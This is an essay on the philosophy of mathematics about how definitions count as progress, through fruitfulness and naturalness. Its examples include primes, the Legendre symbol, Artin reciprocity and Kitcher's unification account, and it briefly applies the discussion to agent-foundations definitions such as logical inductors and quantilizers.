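# Fruitfulness and naturalness of mathematical definitions as measures of progress

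## How a definition can be an advance in knowledge

A mathematical definition fixes the meaning of a term, such as "prime number" or "continuous function", precisely enough for people to prove theorems about the things it covers. It may introduce a new term or replace a looser understanding of an existing one. Mathematicians often count finding the right definition as an achievement in itself, and philosophers have asked what makes a definition right. Their answers draw on two ideas, fruitfulness and naturalness. A definition is fruitful to the extent that it leads to new theorems, better proofs and use in later work. It is natural if it marks a real division in its subject rather than an arbitrary grouping. Both ideas now matter in theoretical research into AI safety, where some central definitions describe idealised reasoners that nobody can build and observe, so the case for those definitions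 has to rest largely on their mathematical merit.

### Definitions as eliminable abbreviations

Mathematicians themselves have described definitions as advances. Tappenden, in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, quotes a retrospective in which the geometer Joe Harris maintained that the progress of algebraic geometry, the study of shapes given by polynomial equations, is "reflected as much in its definitions as in its theorems". Tappenden also cites a textbook by Michael Spivak on Stokes' theorem, which relates an integral over a region to an integral over the region's boundary. Spivak holds that the theorem is trivial because its terms have been properly defined, but that it still has significant consequences. Such definitions can take a long time to develop. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Mathematical Practice* gives the example of the Dirichlet character,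 a kind of function that appeared only implicitly in Dirichlet's proof about primes in arithmetic progressions. Later authors gradually made the concept explicit.

Logic seems to rule out achievements of this kind. On the traditional account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) sets out, a definition adds a new term to a ground language L, producing an expanded language L⁺, and must meet two criteria. Eliminability requires that every formula of L⁺ be provably equivalent in L⁺ to some formula of L, so that a reader can always translate the new term away. Conservativeness requires that any formula of L provable in L⁺ already be provable in L, so that the definition yields no new theorem in the old vocabulary.

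Suppose someone adds to arithmetic a predicate G, with "Gx" meaning "x is greater than 3 and less than 10". Any statement that uses G can be rewritten in terms of 3, 10 and the ordering of the numbers, and any fact about numbers that can be proved with G can be proved without it. Now suppose "Gx" means "x is greater than y and less than 10". Choosing 4 for y makes G true of 5, and choosing 6 makes it false of 5, which is a contradiction. The criteria for definitions are meant to rule out cases like this one, and a definition that meets them seems to add only brevity.

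Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell took both sides of the puzzle within two pages of *Principia Mathematica*, their attempt to derive mathematics from logic. They wrote that definitions are, strictly speaking, "typographical conveniences", but also that a definition of cardinal number may express "a notable advance" because it analyses a common idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions* reproduce the passage on cardinal number.

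A definition can meet the two criteria and still advance knowledge, because they concern only what one can prove in principle. They don't measure how long a proof is, whether anyone would find it, or which further questions a concept leads to. They are also relative to the ground language, and two definitions with the same logical standing in one setting can differ greatly in value once mathematicians move to another.

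Tappenden's example is the word "prime." Schoolchildren learn that a whole number other than 1 is prime if only 1 and the number itself divide it. Over the positive whole numbers, a second definition picks out the same set: a number p other than 1 is prime if, whenever p divides a product bc, it divides b or c. Logic applied to those numbers alone therefore could not separate the two definitions. Number theorists later worked in larger systems, such as the numbers a + b√−5 with a and b whole. There, 2 is still prime by the school definition but not by the second, because it divides 6 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5) without dividing either factor. Number theorists gave the word "prime" to the second property. According to Tappenden, they did so because the most significant facts about primes depend on it.

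The definition in this example is both fruitful and natural, and the two properties are easy to confuse. A definition may be fruitful only because it shortens a statement or removes a few cases from a proof. Tappenden considers whether the Legendre symbol, a piece of notation in number theory, owes its value to accidents of human psychology, before he concludes that it is natural. A definition may also mark a real division long before anyone finds a use for it. People can inspect the record of a definition's fruitfulness, but they have to infer its naturalness, largely from that record.

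### Carnap's criteria and their conflicts

A definition that replaces an existing notion must also be a definition of that notion and not of some other. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term explication for replacing a vague notion, the explicandum, with an exact one, the explicatum, that serves the same purpose better. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, quote the four requirements that Carnap set in 1950.

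- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, though Carnap permitted "considerable differences".
- Exactness: explicit rules govern the new concept's use and place it in a well-connected system of scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept helps people formulate many universal statements, which means laws in an empirical subject and theorems in logic.
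- Simplicity: the new concept is as simple as the other three requirements allow.

Carnap ranked simplicity last. In the passage quoted in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), he used it only to choose between concepts that achieve about the same and seem equally fruitful. He gave no comparable rule for the other three criteria, which conflict with one another.

In Carnap's own example, similarity and fruitfulness conflict. The everyday word "fish" once covered water-dwelling animals generally, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a concept, Piscis, that does not even roughly coincide with it, because they could state many more general truths about the animals in the narrower class. Dutilh Novaes and Reck argue that if an explication is to reveal something the old concept could not, some mismatch between the two is the very goal, and requiring both similarity and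 fruitfulness is inherently paradoxical. They are right that a perfect copy of the old concept would gain nothing, but it does not follow that more mismatch makes a concept more fruitful, and some mismatch is useless. For example, set theorists define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. This secures the one principle that matters, that two pairs are identical exactly when their first components are identical and their second components are too. It also makes x a member of a member of the pair, which is no part of the ordinary idea of a pair and which mathematicians ignore.

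A concept also loses something when it is made more exact. Dutilh Novaes and Reck trace the notion of a deductive argument from the debates of Plato's Academy to Aristotle's definition of a *syllogismos*, and then to his formal system. The definition excluded arguments by analogy and example. The formal system excluded everything except arguments with two premises and a conclusion, each of the form "All A is B" or one of its three variants. Whether the gain was worth the loss depends on what the concept is for. Carnap seems to have accepted this, since according to De Benedetto (2023) his reply to P. F. Strawson's criticism made exactness relative to a task.

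Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, examine a harder case from computer science, the proposal that the class P is the right explication of "feasible computation". P contains the yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input's length n, such as n² or n³. The proposal has much in its favor, since P stays the same under reasonable changes of machine model, is closed under the ordinary ways of combining algorithms, and is the basis of a large part of complexity theory.

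P fits the everyday notion of feasibility more loosely. For every exponent k, P contains problems that no program can solve in fewer than about nᵏ steps, and nobody would call a computation of n¹⁰⁰ steps feasible. Conversely, many people would regard computing the nth Fibonacci number as feasible, since it takes only repeated addition, but it can't be done in polynomial time. Written in binary, n has about log n digits, while the answer has a number of digits proportional to n, so just writing the answer down takes exponentially many steps relative to the length of the input.

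Ladha and colleagues answer that the very hard problems in P are artificial, because theorists construct them solely to be hard, and that problems of real interest mostly have low exponents. Their example is linear programming, the problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Its first polynomial-time method took on the order of n⁴L steps, where L is the number of bits needed to encode the problem, and later work has reduced the exponent of n to about 2.38. They acknowledge that the argument is empirical and holds only as long as the pattern does. They treat the Fibonacci case differently, as a sign that "feasible" has several uses and that an explicator must choose among them. They also ask whether P is the right explication of feasibility or merely technically fruitful, which no list of theorems about P can settle by itself.

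### Natural and arbitrary properties

Philosophers had developed a distinction between natural and arbitrary properties before anyone applied it to mathematics. Its best-known illustration is "grue", a deliberately artificial predicate that Nelson Goodman coined. A thing is grue if someone observes it before a certain time t and finds it green, or observes it after t and finds it blue. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the two generalisations imply different colours for every emerald examined later. Everyone trusts the first, and the reason cannot be how well it fits past observations.

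David Lewis gave the distinction a larger role. According to Tappenden, Lewis was noncommittal about what naturalness consists in, but catalogued its uses. Natural properties ground judgements of similarity and simplicity, help settle what words refer to when usage leaves the matter open, and separate laws of nature from accidental regularities. Tappenden adds that physicists judge whether a relation is simple and lawlike partly by its mathematical form, for instance by whether it is linear, so an account of natural properties in physics already needs some natural properties in mathematics. The intuitive contrast also appears in mathematics, where being divisible by 2 looks like a genuine property, while being either the number π or a Riemann surface of genus 7 (a surface with seven holes) looks like a list.

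One objection is that properties count as natural because they enter into causes and effects, which mathematical properties never do. On this view, "green" supports predictions because being green has effects in the world. Tappenden replies with a case from number theory. Euler worked through examples and correctly conjectured the law of quadratic reciprocity, a pattern relating pairs of primes, decades before Gauss proved it. His induction succeeded even though the properties involved were not causal. This refutes the claim that only causal properties support induction, but it leaves unexplained what supports induction in mathematics.

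A sceptic may also say that "natural" in mathematics means only "convenient". Tappenden answers that mathematicians can argue over whether a concept is natural, with theorems as their reasons, much as natural scientists argue over their own classifications. He concedes that this has no force against someone who thinks all such classifications, in physics as much as in mathematics, are matters of convenience. He claims only that mathematics is on a par with the sciences in this respect, and the example of "prime" gives this claim some support.

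San Mauro and Venturi (2015), in *Naturalness in Mathematics*, studied how mathematicians use the word "natural", partly by searching MathSciNet, a database of some 2.9 million reviews of mathematical publications. They found that use of the word had grown greatly in recent decades. Technical phrases were too rare to be very informative; "natural transformation", a term of category theory, turned up 283 times in the 2000s. They concluded from case studies in set theory and computability theory that naturalness in mathematics is a dynamic notion in which normativity plays a fundamental role. What counts as natural shifts as a subject develops, and calling a definition natural partly recommends it. This is in tension with the idea that natural definitions mark real divisions that exist before anyone finds them, but it doesn't refute that idea, since people can change their minds about a fixed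 fact. A mathematician's use of the word "natural" is therefore weak evidence on its own, and the reasons for using it need to be examined.

Those reasons still lack a settled theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Mathematical Practice* (2026) lists fruitfulness among the epistemic virtues of mathematical work, along with depth, simplicity and beauty. But its detailed discussion covers purity of methods (proving a theorem with only the concepts it involves), explanation, rigor and visualizability, the areas where progress has been more substantial. Anyone who judges a definition by its fruitfulness therefore relies on examples and rules of thumb.

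### Three definitions from AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Agent foundations is the part of it that seeks mathematical definitions of reasoning, agency and safe optimisation. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) wants definitions because a developer first defines the desired behaviour, then finds a way to measure it, and only then trains a system. If the developer of a content recommender leaves "benefit to the user" undefined and measures time spent on the platform, material that makes people angry or addicted can score well.

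Three definitions from this field differ in how far experiments can test them. A logical inductor is a process that prices mathematical sentences, much as a market prices shares, so that no efficiently computable trader can make unbounded profit at bounded risk. A reflective oracle is a device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that may themselves consult the oracle. A quantilizer is a rule that samples an action from the best-scoring fraction q of a trusted base distribution over actions.

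No finite record of prices could confirm or refute that a process is a logical inductor, because the defining condition concerns an endless run of trading, and changing the prices on any finite number of days would not affect whether the process meets it. The known general construction is a program, but it is far too slow to run for any useful length of time. Reflective oracles are further out of reach, because no program can be one. The best available substitute is limit-computable, meaning that a program makes guesses that eventually settle, with no signal that they have settled.

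A quantilizer takes only a few lines of code. A programmer can draw a thousand actions from the base distribution, score them, pick one at random from the top ten, and compare the results with those of always taking the highest scorer. The programmer learns about the task, scoring rule and base distribution used in the trial, but much less about harms that nobody thought to measure, and protecting against those harms is the main reason to want a quantilizer.

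When experiment can't test a definition, it has to be judged on mathematical merit, which mathematicians and philosophers assess in four main ways. The first is unification, in which a definition brings many cases or theorems under one statement rather than just listing them together. The second is explanation, since good definitions tend to support proofs that show why a theorem holds as well as that it holds. The third is later use in other people's work, which has the advantage that outsiders can check it. The fourth is independent rediscovery, in which people arrive at the same definition, or a provably equivalent one, without taking it from one another. Ladha and colleagues credit such a convergence, among several independent models of computation, with strengthening the case for Turing's definition of computability.

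## Unification and the problem of arbitrary groupings

Unification starts with cases that mathematicians have had to treat separately, such as the clauses of a theorem or the branches of a proof. Someone introduces a term that covers them all, and a single statement replaces the list. Mathematicians then have to decide whether the cases really have something in common or whether the term only groups them under one name.

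That decision is the hard part, because a single statement is easy to obtain. Tappenden points out that anyone who defines the predicate "x is a milkshake or Saturn" can produce a "unified theory" of milkshakes and Saturn, but gains nothing by it. Philosophers call such a predicate gerrymandered, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a particular result.

### Quadratic reciprocity and the Legendre symbol

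Tappenden's main example is a definition from number theory that looks gerrymandered. A whole number n is a square modulo p if some square leaves the same remainder as n when divided by p. For example, the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 leave the remainders 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1 when divided by 7, so 1, 2 and 4 are squares modulo 7, while 3, 5 and 6 are not.

The law of quadratic reciprocity relates whether an odd prime p is a square modulo a different odd prime q to whether q is a square modulo p.

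- If at least one of the primes leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, the two questions have the same answer.
- If both primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4, the two questions have opposite answers.

Harold Edwards, whom Tappenden quotes, remarked that the two questions seem unrelated, yet the theorem shows they are practically the same question. Gauss found eight proofs of the law, and a catalogue Tappenden cites lists 221.

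The Legendre symbol turns the answers into numbers. For an odd prime p and a whole number n, mathematicians write the symbol as (n/p), though it is not a fraction, and give it one of three values:

- 1 if n is a square modulo p and p does not divide n;
- −1 if n is not a square modulo p;
- 0 if p divides n.

With this symbol the law fits on one line:

(p/q)(q/p) = (−1)ᵉ, where e = (p − 1)(q − 1)/4.

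The exponent e covers both cases. It is the product of (p − 1)/2 and (q − 1)/2, and each factor is odd exactly when its prime leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. So e is odd, and the right side is −1, exactly when both primes leave remainder 3.

For 3 and 7, (3/7) = −1 because 3 is not a square modulo 7, and (7/3) = 1 because 7 leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, and 1 is a square. The left side is therefore −1. The right side is also −1, because e = 2 × 6/4 = 3. For 5 and 11, (5/11) = 1 because 4² = 16 leaves remainder 5 on division by 11, and (11/5) = 1 because 11 leaves remainder 1 on division by 5. The left side is therefore 1, and so is the right side, because e = 4 × 10/4 = 10.

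The symbol shortens proofs as well as the statement. Gauss's first proof uses nothing more advanced than mathematical induction, but it has eight cases. Dirichlet rewrote it with a slight generalisation of the symbol and needed only two.

### The objection that the symbol hides the cases

A sceptic can reply that the cases remain, because the symbol's definition itself has three clauses. Anyone can shorten a statement by moving its complications into a definition. For example, one could call a pair of primes "tidy" if it obeys the law in its two-case form, and then state the whole law as "every pair of different odd primes is tidy". Philosophers who write about properties often distrust predicates that join alternatives with "or", and "grue" is the standard example. In Tappenden's strong statement of the objection, the form of the definition is enough to show that the symbol is a hack.

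He answers that mathematicians have studied the function itself, and that their results bear on whether it is natural. The simplest results are that it is periodic, since adding p to n leaves (n/p) unchanged, and multiplicative, meaning that (mn/p) = (m/p)(n/p) for any whole numbers m and n. Periodicity follows at once from the definition, but multiplicativity takes a proof, because it implies that the product of two non-squares is always a square. Modulo 7, for example, 3 and 5 are non-squares, and their product 15 leaves remainder 1, which is a square.

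Together with the reciprocity law, these properties give a quick way to determine whether a number is a square modulo a prime. For example, to find out whether 15 is a square modulo 101, one can split (15/101) into (3/101)(5/101), which is easier than checking the squares one by one. Since 101 leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, the law lets one invert each symbol without changing its sign. Then (3/101) = (101/3) = (2/3) = −1 and (5/101) = (101/5) = (1/5) = 1. The product is −1, so 15 is not a square modulo 101.

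An arbitrary function would be unlikely to behave so well. Suppose a function assigns 1 to numbers whose remainder on division by 7 is even, and −1 to those whose remainder is odd. This function is also periodic, but it is not multiplicative, because it gives −1 to 3, to 5 and to their product. For each odd prime p, the Legendre symbol is the only multiplicative function on the remainders 1 to p − 1 that takes both of the values 1 and −1. Any such function must give 1 to every square, because (−1)² and 1² are both 1. It must also give 1 to exactly half of the remainders, and exactly half of them are squares, so it gives −1 to all the others. The symbol can therefore be defined on these remainders without mentioning squares or separate cases.

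The more impressive evidence came from the search for similar laws about cubes, fourth powers and beyond. To deal with fourth powers, Gauss had to extend the whole numbers to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole and i is the square root of −1. Nearly a century after Gauss, David Hilbert placed finding the most general reciprocity law for any number field ninth on his list of central problems. The Artin reciprocity law, the landmark result of that search, covers "abelian" extensions of number systems, meaning those whose symmetries give the same result in whatever order they are combined.

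Artin's law centres on a function called the Artin symbol. It takes a number system, a larger system that contains it, and a prime, and gives a symmetry of the larger system. In the case of squares, the number system is the rational numbers, and the larger system is formed by adding the square root of q*, where q* is whichever of q and −q leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. The larger system has exactly two symmetries, one that leaves every number fixed and one that swaps √q* with −√q*. For an odd prime p other than q, the Artin symbol is the first symmetry if q* is a square modulo p and the second if it is not. If the first symmetry is written as 1 and the second as −1, the Artin symbol becomes the Legendre symbol (q*/p).

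This also makes the link between the two original questions less mysterious. Artin's law implies that the output depends only on the remainder of p modulo q, is multiplicative, and takes both values. The only such function is (p/q), so (q*/p) = (p/q), which is a form of quadratic reciprocity. With other inputs, the same law yields cubic and higher reciprocity laws.

Tappenden concludes that nobody can tell whether a concept is artificially disjunctive from the form of its definition alone. The example supports this claim well because the three-clause and one-clause definitions pick out the same function.

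### Kitcher's account of explanation as unification

A general theory of explanation might let us identify genuine unifications in advance. Kitcher (1989), in *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure*, proposed that to explain facts is to unify them. On his account, a derivation is an explanation only if it belongs to the "explanatory store", the set of derivations that best organises everything a scientific community accepts.

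Kitcher compares sets of derivations by the argument patterns they use. A pattern is the outline of an argument, with dummy letters in some places, instructions for filling them in, and a record of which lines are premises and which follow from others. One line of a pattern in genetics might be "Organisms homozygous for A develop P", with instructions to replace A with the name of a gene variant and P with the name of a trait. A set of derivations unifies better if it yields more conclusions, uses fewer patterns, and uses more stringent patterns, which are harder for an argument to fit. Without the demand for stringency, a pattern loose enough to fit any argument would count as the greatest possible unification. Kitcher doesn't say how to weigh these three factors against each other.

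Kitcher applies the account to mathematics, including the choice between definitions. A group, the structure that mathematicians use to study symmetry, is usually defined as a set with an associative operation, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. For finite sets, a second definition covers exactly the same objects. It replaces the identity and inverses with the requirement that division, wherever it is possible, has a single answer. Mathematicians prefer the usual definition, and some call it more natural. Kitcher attributes this preference to unification, because the usual axioms also work for infinite groups, so one pattern of derivation covers both cases. For infinite sets, the second definition admits structures that are not groups. The positive whole numbers under addition satisfy it, with subtraction in the role of division, but they have neither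 an identity nor inverses.

Kitcher gives a similar account of the history of algebra. Mathematicians had long used separate tricks to solve equations of the second, third and fourth degrees, but Lagrange thought these derivations failed to show why a general formula exists in each case. Galois later supplied a single criterion that covers all of them.

The account works only if it bans gerrymandered predicates. Kitcher discusses a magician who hexes some table salt, which then dissolves in water. The hex does not explain why the salt dissolves, because chemistry already covers both hexed and unhexed salt, so a hexing pattern would add an unnecessary pattern. But a defender of magic could coin the predicate "is either hexed, or is unhexed and has molecular structure NaCl" and claim to have only one pattern again. Kitcher blocks this move by requiring patterns to use projectable predicates,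 which people can rely on when extending a generalisation from known cases to new ones.

This ban is hard to apply to mathematical definitions. Tappenden argued earlier that projectability seems to make no sense in mathematics, although he later allowed that conjecturing from examples and then checking might give it some basis. A more serious difficulty, which Kitcher himself raises, is that the ban relies on a shared language to determine what is artificial. If people may change their language to explain more, someone can propose a new language in which the gerrymandered predicate is ordinary. Kitcher replies that there must be principles for deciding which changes of language are acceptable, and that they are strong enough to exclude such tricks, but he offers no general account of them.

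This gap matters a lot in mathematics, because introducing a definition changes the language. The ban excludes "milkshake or Saturn", which everyone already considers artificial, but it doesn't settle whether a new term such as the Legendre symbol is artificial. In *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier*, Roland argues that Kitcher doesn't satisfactorily answer the broader worry that people who pursue unification too enthusiastically will impose artificial structure on the world.

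Counting patterns can also conflict with mathematicians' judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* describes a case from the study of real closed fields, which are number systems with the same basic algebraic properties as the real numbers. A transfer principle allows mathematicians to prove a statement for the real numbers and infer it for every real closed field. Gregory Brumfiel, a specialist in the area, refused to use the principle in his 1979 book because he thought such proofs establish a result for the other fields without explaining why it holds there. In 2008 Hafner and Mancosu tested Kitcher's account on three methods of proof in this area and found that its predictions about which ones explain contradicted practitioners' judgements. Frans replied in 2021 with a more modest position, that proofs can contribute to understanding by unifying,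 and gave examples as elementary as Pythagoras' theorem.

The case counts against Kitcher's way of measuring unity more than against the idea that unity is a merit. Brumfiel's own proofs were also unified, since he insisted on arguments that work the same way for every real closed field. He objected to proving a result for one field and transferring it to the others.

### Corfield on mathematical kinds

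If no general rule separates real groupings from arbitrary ones, we can still compare examples of each. Corfield (2005), in *Mathematical Kinds, or Being Kind to Mathematics*, argues that mathematicians work with something very like the natural kinds of science, groupings such as copper or mammals that seem to reflect how the world is divided. He illustrates the contrast between real and arbitrary groupings with two facts about 13. The first is that 13 and its digit reversal, 31, are both prime. The second is that 13 is prime and equals 2² + 3².

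The first fact leads to nothing interesting. It holds for 17 and 71 but not for 19, since 91 = 7 × 13. It also depends on writing numbers in base ten. In other bases, the reversal of thirteen is prime except in base 6, where it is 8, and base 13, where it is 1. Corfield therefore coins "cubeprime" for a number that is either prime or a perfect cube, and states the law that the reversal of thirteen is cubeprime in any base. The law also holds for 2, 3, 5 and 7, but it fails for 11. In base 4, eleven is written 23, and its reversal, 32, is fourteen. To keep the law, Corfield has to coin "cubeprimeproduct", which also admits products of two primes.

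The second fact leads to a theorem. The primes 5, 17 and 29 are also sums of two squares, while 7, 11, 19 and 23 are not. A square leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 4, so no sum of two squares can leave remainder 3. In the seventeenth century, Fermat worked out that a prime is a sum of two squares exactly when it is 2 or leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. Mathematicians are still developing his method of descent, which shows that any counterexample would imply a smaller one. Gauss later connected the pattern with his extended whole numbers, in which 13 is no longer prime because it factors as (2 + 3i)(2 − 3i). The remainder on division by 4 also separates the two cases of quadratic reciprocity.

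Both "cubeprime" and the Legendre symbol have definitions that list alternatives, so the list can't be what makes "cubeprime" arbitrary. The two definitions differed when people applied them to new cases. Corfield had to add a clause to "cubeprime" as soon as he reached 11, and the clause only removed that exception. The clauses of the Legendre symbol needed no change for any pair of primes, and they turned out to follow from a simpler description.

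How complicated a definition looks also depends on the language it is written in. Corfield defines a groupoid, a generalisation of a group, in two ways. The definition in terms of sets takes a paragraph of functions and conditions. In category theory, a general theory of objects and the arrows between them, a groupoid is "a small category in which every arrow is invertible". The complex numbers can also look absurdly contrived if one builds them as pairs of real numbers, each real number as a cut in the rationals, each rational as a class of pairs of integers, and so on. The philosopher José Bernardete called them flagrantly gerrymandered. Corfield thinks this is unfair to the complex numbers.

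Groupoids show what a live dispute about naturalness looks like. Corfield imagines three parties to it.

- One thinks that "groupoid" is no better than "cubeprime", and can point out that the definition admits monstrosities. An example is a groupoid that combines an enormous symmetry group with a sorting of the people within 100 metres by the first letter of their surnames.
- Another compares "groupoid" with "bush", a useful word that doesn't name a natural kind. This party notes that the maps from one groupoid to another form a groupoid, while the maps from one group to another do not form a group, so groupoids are handy even for people who care only about groups.
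- The last compares it with "copper", and cites the number of separate theories in which groupoids turn up, along with applications to crystals and the energy levels of atoms.

All three parties agree that some concepts are gerrymandered and others are not, and disagree only about whether the concept of a groupoid is. The first party's example is weaker than it looks, because even well-accepted concepts have equally arbitrary instances. A set may contain a milkshake and Saturn, but nobody considers this a flaw in the concept of a set.

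Corfield leaves open whether mathematical kinds depend on human interests. Cooks and zoologists classify animals differently, and the philosopher John Dupré holds that both classifications pick out real features, though which features they pick out depends on the classifiers' interests. Corfield raises the possibility that the classes of problems in computational complexity theory, such as P, depend in this way on an interest in what present kinds of technology can compute. If they do, a definition could genuinely unify its cases and still owe its importance to people's interests.

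### The time it takes and the limits of the test

The Legendre symbol passes the test because people studied the function in its own right, beyond the theorem it was meant to shorten. Its periodicity and multiplicativity are easy to prove, but they are modest evidence, since many unimportant functions also have these properties. Stronger evidence came with Artin's law, nearly 200 years after Euler's conjecture, and required new number systems and a reformulation of the original question. A mathematician of Gauss's day could reasonably have believed that the symbol was natural, but could not have given the best reasons for believing it. A lack of evidence about a recent definition therefore counts only slightly against it, particularly if few people have looked.

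Even a long record of generalisation does not by itself show that a definition is natural, because any function can be made a special case of another. Let f be any function, and define F(n, k) as f(n) when k is 1 and as the Legendre symbol (n/7) when k is 2. Then f and the symbol are both special cases of F, but F groups them as arbitrarily as "milkshake or Saturn" groups milkshakes with Saturn. Tappenden concedes that such generalisations are always available and that most are completely uninteresting. Being a special case therefore counts in a definition's favour only if the general function is itself natural, which raises the same question about that function.

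The emergence of the Legendre symbol from the Artin symbol is also less surprising than it may seem, since the mathematicians who worked towards Artin's law were looking for a law that included quadratic reciprocity as a special case. But they could not arrange in advance for a single function to cover the cubic and higher laws too, or for the investigation to connect subjects as distant as the division of the circle, quadratic forms, complex analysis and elliptic functions.

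Tappenden relies on these connections and on mathematicians' view that the general theory explains why the two questions about p and q are linked. These are good reasons to call the Artin symbol natural, but they concern the proofs that a definition supports and how other people use it. Judging whether a unification is genuine therefore depends on the tests of explanation and later use.

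## Explanatory proofs and the reasons given for definitions

Two definitions can pick out the same things and still differ in merit. Under the test of explanation, the better definition is the one that the explanatory proofs depend on.

Tappenden reaches this test by asking what Spivak could mean by the "significant consequences" of a trivial theorem. Every statement has infinitely many consequences, most of them as empty as the step from A to "A and A". He answers that mathematicians count a consequence as significant when it helps answer a "why" question that matters to them, though he doesn't claim this is the only way a consequence can be significant.

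By Stokes' theorem, integrating a quantity over the boundary of a region gives the same result as integrating its derivative over the region. If the region is the interval from a to b and the quantity is a function f, this becomes the fundamental theorem of calculus, that the integral of f′ from a to b is f(b) − f(a). Other choices give Green's theorem for regions in the plane and Gauss's theorem for regions in space, which students often learn separately. One short proof covers them all because the hard thinking went into the definitions of "derivative", "boundary" and "integral".

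### Prime and irreducible numbers

The word "prime" illustrates the test. Its school definition is in terms of a number's own divisors, and its divisibility definition is in terms of the products that a number divides. Both definitions apply to the same positive whole numbers.

The two definitions of a prime agree because whole numbers allow division with remainder. Suppose p is prime by the school definition and divides bc but not b. Then p and b share no divisor except 1, and repeated division with remainder yields whole numbers x and y, possibly negative, such that px + by = 1. Multiplying by c gives pcx + bcy = c. Since p divides both terms on the left, it divides c.

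This argument fails for the numbers a + b√−5. Each such number has a norm, a² + 5b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. The number 2 has norm 4, so if it split into two factors other than 1, 2 and their negatives, each factor would have norm 2. No whole numbers a and b give a² + 5b² = 2, so 2 doesn't split. The numbers 3, 1 + √−5 and 1 − √−5, whose norms are 9, 6 and 6, don't split either, because no number in the system has norm 2 or 3. So the equation 6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5) breaks 6 into unsplittable numbers in two different ways. Number theorists call such numbers irreducible and reserve "prime" for numbers that meet the divisibility definition, which 2 does not.

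The larger system also shows which definition each part of the main theorem about primes needs. The theorem says that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order. To prove that a factorisation exists, one splits a number repeatedly until nothing splits further. This needs only the school definition, and it also works for the numbers a + b√−5, since the norms keep shrinking. To prove that the factorisation is unique, one compares two factorisations of the same number. A prime in one list divides the product of the other list, so by the divisibility property it divides a number in that list and must equal it. One cancels the pair and repeats. Without the divisibility property, the argument fails at its first step and the conclusion can be false, as it is for 6 in the larger system.

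So the school definition explains why factorisations exist, and the divisibility definition explains why they are unique. Uniqueness is the more surprising fact, and much of number theory builds on it. Number theorists lose nothing by preferring the divisibility definition, because in these systems any number that meets it is also irreducible.

Tappenden uses an example from Hilary Putnam to address the possible objection that number theorists have only changed the meaning of a word. Physicists could once treat "kinetic energy is ½mv²" as true by definition, until relativity led them to give it up. One can say that they changed the definition for convenience or that they discovered something about kinetic energy, but neither description quite fits. Tappenden thinks it matters little which description people choose, as long as they recognise the change as an advance in knowledge. He applies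 the same reasoning to the Legendre symbol. If Artin's law explains quadratic reciprocity, then the "real definition" of the symbol is the one that treats it as a special case of the Artin symbol, even though the three-clause definition came first.

### Steiner, Lange and the place of understanding

The test presupposes that people can tell which proofs explain. Mathematicians talk as if they can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the number theorist L. J. Mordell, who complained in 1959 that a proof in Euclid can be logical and convincing and still "throw no light on the why and wherefore". Philosophers have tried to say what such proofs lack. Kitcher looked to unification, and Mark Steiner and Marc Lange have also offered influential accounts.

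Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof refers to a characterising property of something in the theorem and makes it evident that the result depends on this property. A characterising property singles out an object within a family of related objects. *Motivated proofs* (2020) notes that Steiner also required the proof to be generalisable. *On the depth of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes this requirement as a "deformation test", meaning that if the original object is replaced with a related one that has its own characterising property, the same proof should yield a new theorem.

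A proof that √2 is irrational illustrates the idea. If √2 were a fraction a/b, then a² would equal 2b². Each prime occurs an even number of times in the factorisation of a square, so 2 would occur an even number of times in a² and an odd number of times in 2b². This is impossible, since a number has only one prime factorisation. The same argument shows that √n is irrational for any whole number n unless every prime occurs an even number of times in n, that is, unless n is a perfect square. The proof therefore shows that √2 is irrational because a prime occurs an odd number of times in the factorisation of 2. It uses unique factorisation, so it depends on the divisibility property.

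The main objection to Steiner's account is that it doesn't cover all the proofs that mathematicians find explanatory. Hafner and Mancosu argued this in 2005 with detailed case studies. *It's a Matter of Principle* (2018) uses Steiner's account to discuss explanation in quantum theory. It acknowledges such criticism but treats the account as useful for separating explanatory derivations from the rest.

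The account faces a further difficulty when used to choose between definitions. *It's a Matter of Principle* also points out that a property characterises an object only relative to a family, and that one object can belong to many families. Within the positive whole numbers, the school property and the divisibility property characterise the primes equally well. They pick out different elements only if the family includes larger number systems, and Steiner's criterion doesn't determine which family to use.

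Lange ties explanation to a striking feature of the theorem that prompts people to ask why it is there. For instance, the equation x² − 2x + 5 = 0 has the solutions 1 + 2i and 1 − 2i, and the non-real solutions of every polynomial equation with real coefficients pair up in this way. A symmetry in the problem explains this symmetry in the solutions. Swapping i and −i throughout keeps every sum and product correct and every real coefficient unchanged, so it turns solutions into solutions.

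*On the depth of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* objects that Lange's account risks circularity. He holds that explanatory power makes a proof deep and that using a salient feature makes it explanatory, but the feature would count as salient because deep proofs use it. Lange needs a measure of salience that doesn't refer to depth. This looks possible for the paired solutions, because people notice the pairing before they have any proof. It looks harder for "prime", because having no other divisors stands out to almost everyone, while the divisibility property stands out mainly to people who already know what depends on it.

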